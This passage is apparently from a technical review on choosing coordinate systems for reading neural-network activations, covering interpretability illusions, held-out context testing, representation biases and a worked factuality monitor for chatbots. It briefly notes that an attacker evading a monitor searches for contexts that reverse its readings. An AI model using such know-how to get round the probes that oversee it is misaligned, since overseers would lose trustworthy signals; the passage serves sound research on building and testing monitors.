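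The same axis passes every test within A and within C, although its sign differs between them. Only the swap from A to C reveals the reversal. Swapping the plane of the first two coordinates works within each of the three contexts but fails from A to B, where the network would output 0. Swaps within contexts show only that the subspace contains the variable in each one, so a researcher who wants readings to be comparable across contexts should also test swaps between them.

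### Swaps that act through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a successful swap can be misleading. Suppose part of a network has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network uses it. The second strongly affects the output but is 0 for every normal input. The network handles the concept somewhere else.

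Swapping the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a source activation of (1, 0) into a base activation of (−1, 0) has a different effect. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1), so the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs, and the output changes as though v carried the concept. The search is likely to find such directions because it selects for directions that change the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this kind in GPT-2 Small, including in a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object.

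Two checks show the problem in the example. Swapping both coordinates gives (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output, so the larger swap has less effect than the smaller one it contains. Removing the unread part of v leaves (0, 1), and swapping along that direction changes nothing because the second coordinate is 0 in both runs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some explanations most researchers would accept also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion. The checks are useful for choosing coordinates either way, because a coordinate that affects the output only through values absent from normal runs can't explain what the model normally does. Huang and Hahn's subspaces are less exposed to this problem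 because their method found them from the arrangement of activations, without searching for effects on the output. But their patches could still produce values that neither run contained.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a linear subspace, but a network might store a variable along a curve, which a more flexible map could capture. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes trivial when the map is unrestricted, because under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two.

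The proof relies on the fact that, if every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and output them as coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can return whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the same two-person task with 100% accuracy on the swaps, although these models couldn't do the task.

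One reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out this construction. Sutter and colleagues point out that the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how networks store information that the swaps can't justify. A researcher can still get evidence by fixing the type of map in advance and running the same search on an untrained network and with a wrong algorithm. If the trained network matches the proposed algorithm much better on new inputs than these controls match, the map's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

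Using separate coordinates for each context is a step towards allowing unrestricted maps. Each subspace may be linear, but a rule that identifies the context and then selects a subspace is nonlinear. The rule becomes more flexible with each added context, and with few inputs per context it could match almost any algorithm. Researchers can test the individual subspaces on new inputs from the same contexts. To test the rule, they have to hold out whole contexts and decide in advance how the rule will choose coordinates for them.

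## Making the choice for a given purpose, and the evidence to demand

People usually choose a coordinate system to detect a property, compare it between contexts, explain how the network produces its output, or change that output. These purposes require different evidence. For example, information that the network never uses can help detect a property but can't explain the output. It therefore helps to write down the claim first, then look for the simplest coordinate system that supports it.

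### From the claim to a coordinate system

1. State the claim in one sentence, including the contexts it covers and a result that would refute it.
2. Decide what the readings must provide: an order for ranking items, a sign and a stable threshold for flagging them, or a common unit and zero for comparing amounts between contexts.
3. Fit one fixed axis to several contexts together, freeze it, and test it on contexts that played no part in the fitting. If it supports the claim, keep it.
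4. If it fails, use the sequence of fits to find out what changed, and make the smallest correction that works. For a shift, subtract each context's mean. If the gaps between items change but their order doesn't, read only the order. If the concept's direction stays within a few dimensions, use a subspace. If the direction turns or reverses, compare items with labelled reference items, or identify the context and use a separate chart.
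5. To explain or change the output, also intervene in every kind of context that the claim covers. For steering alone, this step is enough, because a vector can have the intended effect even if nobody can read a meaningful number along it.
6. If no system passes, report that no reading is warranted.

The corrections in step 4 need more labels, more computation or a way to recognise the context. To justify these requirements, a more complex coordinate system should improve results in the worst held-out context by more than the typical difference between two fits of the same system.

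| Coordinate system | What a person can say | What must stay constant | Test that could refute it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed axis | "This item scores higher than that one, in any of these contexts" | The axis and its sign, plus the offset if there is a threshold | Score whole held-out contexts with a frozen probe | Whether the network uses the reading |
| Reference items | "This item is more like the known true examples than the known false ones" | What the reference items mean to the network | Check the network's answers about the reference items, and repeat with different ones | A change that affects the item and the reference items alike |
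| Rank order | "This item comes above that one" | The order, including which end is high | Compute signed rank correlations, overall and among similar items | How large a difference is, or whether an item passes a threshold |
| Subspace or curve | "Information about this concept lies in these few dimensions" | The subspace, though not the direction within it | Refit within the subspace in a held-out context, and compare with random subspaces of similar variance | What a value means when the context is unknown |
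| Separate charts with transports | "A reading of 3 here corresponds to a reading of 3 there" | The rule that identifies the context, and the meaning of the items used to fit the transport | Carry a probe to another context and score it on labelled items there | A change shared by all the items used for fitting |
| Coordinates defined by interventions | "Raising this coordinate raises the value the network uses" | The effect of the same step in each context | Swap values between contexts, and repeat with a wrong algorithm and an untrained network | That no other part of the network has the same effect |

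Neuroscientists face a similar question when they say that a brain region "represents" something. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for such claims into four kinds. Let s be the feature of interest, r the neural response and n some other feature, such as the context. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty, and mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

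- *Sensitivity*, I(s; r) / H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes.
- *Specificity*, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the variation in r that s accounts for.
- *Invariance*, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), is 1 if n explains none of the variation in r that remains once s is known.
- *Functionality* means that later processes use the information about s in r. Interventions provide the strongest evidence for it.

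A coordinate can have high sensitivity even if its readings reverse completely between contexts. In the four-item example, suppose contexts A and C are equally common. The reading r on the first coordinate runs from 1 to 4 in A and from −1 to −4 in C, so each reading identifies a single size and the sensitivity is 1. The invariance is 0, because for any given size the context fully determines the reading.

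However, the invariance is also 0 for the axis (1, 1, 0) in contexts A and B, where the readings differ only by a shift of 10. Low invariance therefore shows that the context changes the readings, but not whether it shifts or reverses them.

Pohl and colleagues give two warnings that apply directly to probes. A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. The results also depend on which features the experimenter varies. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone tests ripe green apples. Pohl and colleagues suggest that their framework could apply to artificial networks, but all their examples come from brains.

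### Testing on whole contexts

Holding out items shows whether a coordinate system works for new items in familiar contexts, but a claim about new contexts requires holding out whole contexts. Paraphrases of one prompt, or turns from one conversation, should go on the same side of the train-test split, since otherwise the test contexts are near copies of the training contexts.

Choosing between coordinate systems also uses up data, so the contexts need to be split into separate groups for fitting, choosing and final testing. The researcher should fix the layer, position, threshold and any rule for identifying the context before looking at the final group. Suppose instead that someone tries 20 combinations of layer and coordinate system on the same twelve test contexts, and that each combination reverses in 20% of all contexts. Each combination has a 0.8¹² ≈ 7% chance of passing all twelve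 tests. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹²)²⁰ ≈ 76%. Real failures overlap, which lowers this figure, but the selected combination will still tend to look better than it is.

The researcher should also report the score in the worst context, because the average can be high even when the probe reverses in one context. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 in eleven contexts and 0.10 in a twelfth averages (11 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 12 ≈ 0.88, the same as a probe that scores 0.88 in every context. The lowest of many scores is low partly by chance, so the researcher should retest that context with new items.

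A reading that holds in every tested context may still reverse in an untested one. If a fraction p of contexts reverse the reading, n randomly drawn contexts will include none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 12, this is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so a test of twelve contexts is more likely than not to find no reversal. Bringing this probability below 5% takes 59 contexts, or 299 if only 1% of contexts reverse the reading. If a researcher tests twelve contexts and finds no reversal, the true rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

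Testing many contexts can take only a few labels in each. Suppose a probe ranks 95% of true–false pairs correctly in normal contexts and 5% in reversed ones. The majority result from five independent pairs then misclassifies a context as normal or reversed only about 0.1% of the time. At five pairs per context, testing 59 contexts takes 295 labelled pairs. Detecting smaller losses of accuracy takes more pairs.

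These figures assume random draws from the contexts in which people will use the model, and such a sample is hard to get. Before release, the conversations don't exist. After release, privacy rules may prevent the developer from reading them, and outside researchers usually have no access. A sample also goes out of date as people find new uses for the model and developers replace it with new versions. Turns from the same conversation are related, so 59 of them don't count as 59 independent draws. Specialised conversations are hard to label, and leaving them out biases the sample.

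An attacker trying to evade a monitor will search for contexts that reverse it, however rare they are. A practical substitute for random sampling is to list the main kinds of context, sample within each, and add contexts designed to cause reversals. The results then apply to the listed kinds, and the calculation above no longer gives a bound for deployment.

### Features that are easy to find

A test can assess only the coordinates that someone proposes, and common methods find some features much more readily than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that discusses the group's peer-reviewed experiments from 2024, describes a small network that learned to classify each input in two ways, one based on a simple linear feature of the input and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network learned both classifications perfectly, and its final step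 read both linearly from the same layer. Yet the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the linear feature and little sign of the nonlinear one.

Part of this gap came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first made the gap smaller. The same group found similar biases in transformers, as well as a bias towards features that are more common in the training data.

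Methods that use variance to choose directions or judge a fit can miss important changes in low-variance features. Suppose a new context reverses a feature that carries 5% of the variance and leaves everything else unchanged. If a researcher predicts the new activations with a shift alone, the error along that feature is twice the feature's deviation from its mean, so the total squared error is 4 × 5% = 20% of the variance and R² is 0.80. For a feature with 1% of the variance, R² is 0.96, and the researcher might conclude that nothing important changed. Anyone interested in a particular concept should check the fit on that concept's readings as well as the overall fit.

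Interventions don't remove the bias, because researchers usually use the same methods to decide where to intervene. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution and make the first look like the only cause. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues recommend characterising the system's behaviour as completely as possible, which makes it easier to notice behaviour that the known features don't explain.

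Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate values are unreadable without the key. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect networks to use simpler formats. Still, the example shows that a system can use information that no simple coordinate system reveals.

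### A factuality monitor for long conversations

Suppose a company wants to flag false statements by its chatbot. It claims that a reading below a certain threshold means a statement is probably false, at any turn and on any topic. For this kind of detection, the company needs a stable sign and threshold, but it doesn't have to show that the model uses the reading.

The contexts are kinds of conversation, such as tutoring, medical advice and role play, at various lengths. The company fits one probe to some of them, chooses the layer and threshold on others, and tests on the rest. Each test conversation needs labelled true and false statements on its own topic rather than general-knowledge questions, because Lampinen and colleagues found that readings for general facts can hold steady while those for the conversation's topic reverse.

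If the probe scores 0.95 in eleven kinds of conversation and 0.10 in role play, the company could reverse the probe's sign during role play. But it would need a classifier to recognise role play, and each classifier error would turn a correct reading into a wrong one. The company would also have to test the combined system on new kinds of role play.

Alternatively, the company could use known true and false statements on the same topic as reference items. If all statements on the topic reverse together, the comparison still correctly identifies whether a statement is true. It hides the reversal, which is an advantage for a monitor that only has to catch falsehoods but would be a flaw in a study of what the model represents. This method requires labelled statements on every topic and extra runs of the model at each turn.

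A less demanding method is to use the labelled statements to check whether the monitor still works. Every few turns, the company tests several of them in separate copies of the conversation. If the known true statements no longer score clearly above the known false ones, the monitor should report "no reading". It should do the same for topics without labelled statements and for kinds of conversation unlike any the company has tested. The company should send those conversations to a different check instead of counting them as safe.

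### An explanation of how a model tracks people

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a model keeps track of the people named in the prompt "Tom has the map. Maria has the key. Lena has the lamp. What does Tom have?" The explanation has to concern information that the model uses, so the researcher needs interventions from the start.

An axis for "Tom rather than Maria" is a poor first choice, since models can find facts by their order of mention instead of by name. A better choice is a small subspace, found by swapping values between prompts as in distributed alignment search. To learn what it holds, the researcher needs a swap for which the competing explanations predict different answers. The source prompt could be "Maria has the coin. Lena has the rope. Tom has the bell. What does Lena have?" The researcher copies the values in the subspace from this prompt into the original one.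 The model should then answer:

- "lamp" if the subspace holds the person, because Lena has the lamp in the original prompt;
- "key" if it holds the order of mention, because Lena's fact comes second in the source and the key comes second in the original;
- "rope" if it holds the answer itself;
- "map" if the swap has no effect.

The researcher should repeat the swap with many names, objects and orders, then try it between different kinds of text, such as from a list to a story or dialogue. If the swaps work in lists but fail in stories, the researcher can still publish an explanation of how the model handles lists. The company can't narrow its claim so easily, because it doesn't control which conversations its users have.

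The researcher can also use different coordinates for lists and stories if they fix the rule for choosing between them in advance and the rule works on new kinds of text. The extra complexity is less of a problem here than in a monitor, where someone has to read a number at each turn.

A failed swap would be weaker evidence than a successful one. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network seems not to follow an algorithm, but only because the researcher chose the wrong basis. A successful swap doesn't rule out that the model also uses a second method. To check, the researcher could remove the order information and measure how often the model still answers correctly.

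The researcher should not report an explanation if the swaps work equally well in an untrained network or fail on every kind of text that wasn't used to find the subspace. If the answers are a mixture of "lamp" and "key", the researcher should not name the subspace after either the person or the order unless they can predict which prompts produce which answer.

### Whether people understand a model better

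A coordinate system can pass all these tests and still be hard to use. The standard measure of usefulness is *simulatability*, or how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is more relevant here because changing the context changes the input.

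We found no study in which people use both a fixed coordinate system and a context-dependent one to predict the same model's output. The closest evidence compares two fixed systems. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 participants images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a learned direction in an image classifier. Participants then chose which of two new images shared the same pattern. They did better with the learned directions, especially in deeper layers. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The study measured whether people could recognise a visual pattern, not whether they could predict the network's output. For language models, Colin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of neurons and learned features in which one of that study's authors did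 all the rating.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) had people adjust the coordinates of a small generative model until its output matched a target. Participants' performance distinguished models whose coordinates corresponded to simple factors, such as size and position, from models whose coordinates mixed these factors. The meaning of each coordinate didn't depend on a separate context, but researchers could adapt the task by making the effect of one coordinate reverse in some contexts.

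Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. When they also saw the model's explanations of its own answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with 377 participants, reports a similar mismatch for image models. Participants were most confident about the features of one model, but those features were among the hardest to locate or describe correctly.

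The same preprint shows why such experiments need a control with uninformative explanations. In a common test with two possible answers, participants scored 60% on one model and 54% on another even when the example images revealed almost nothing about the feature. When scores were compared with these baselines instead of 50%, the model that had seemed less interpretable ranked higher.

Some researchers avoid the cost of human studies by training a second model to stand in for people, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). That may not work for this question, because in the study with 28 participants, a language model judge matched the participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

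A direct experiment would randomly assign people to see readings from a fixed axis, readings from a context-dependent system with the context named, or scrambled readings. They would then predict the model's answers in several contexts, including one where the meaning of the fixed axis reverses. The fixed axis should mislead people in that context, but the context-dependent system requires them to notice the context and apply the right rule, and they may make enough mistakes to cancel its advantage.
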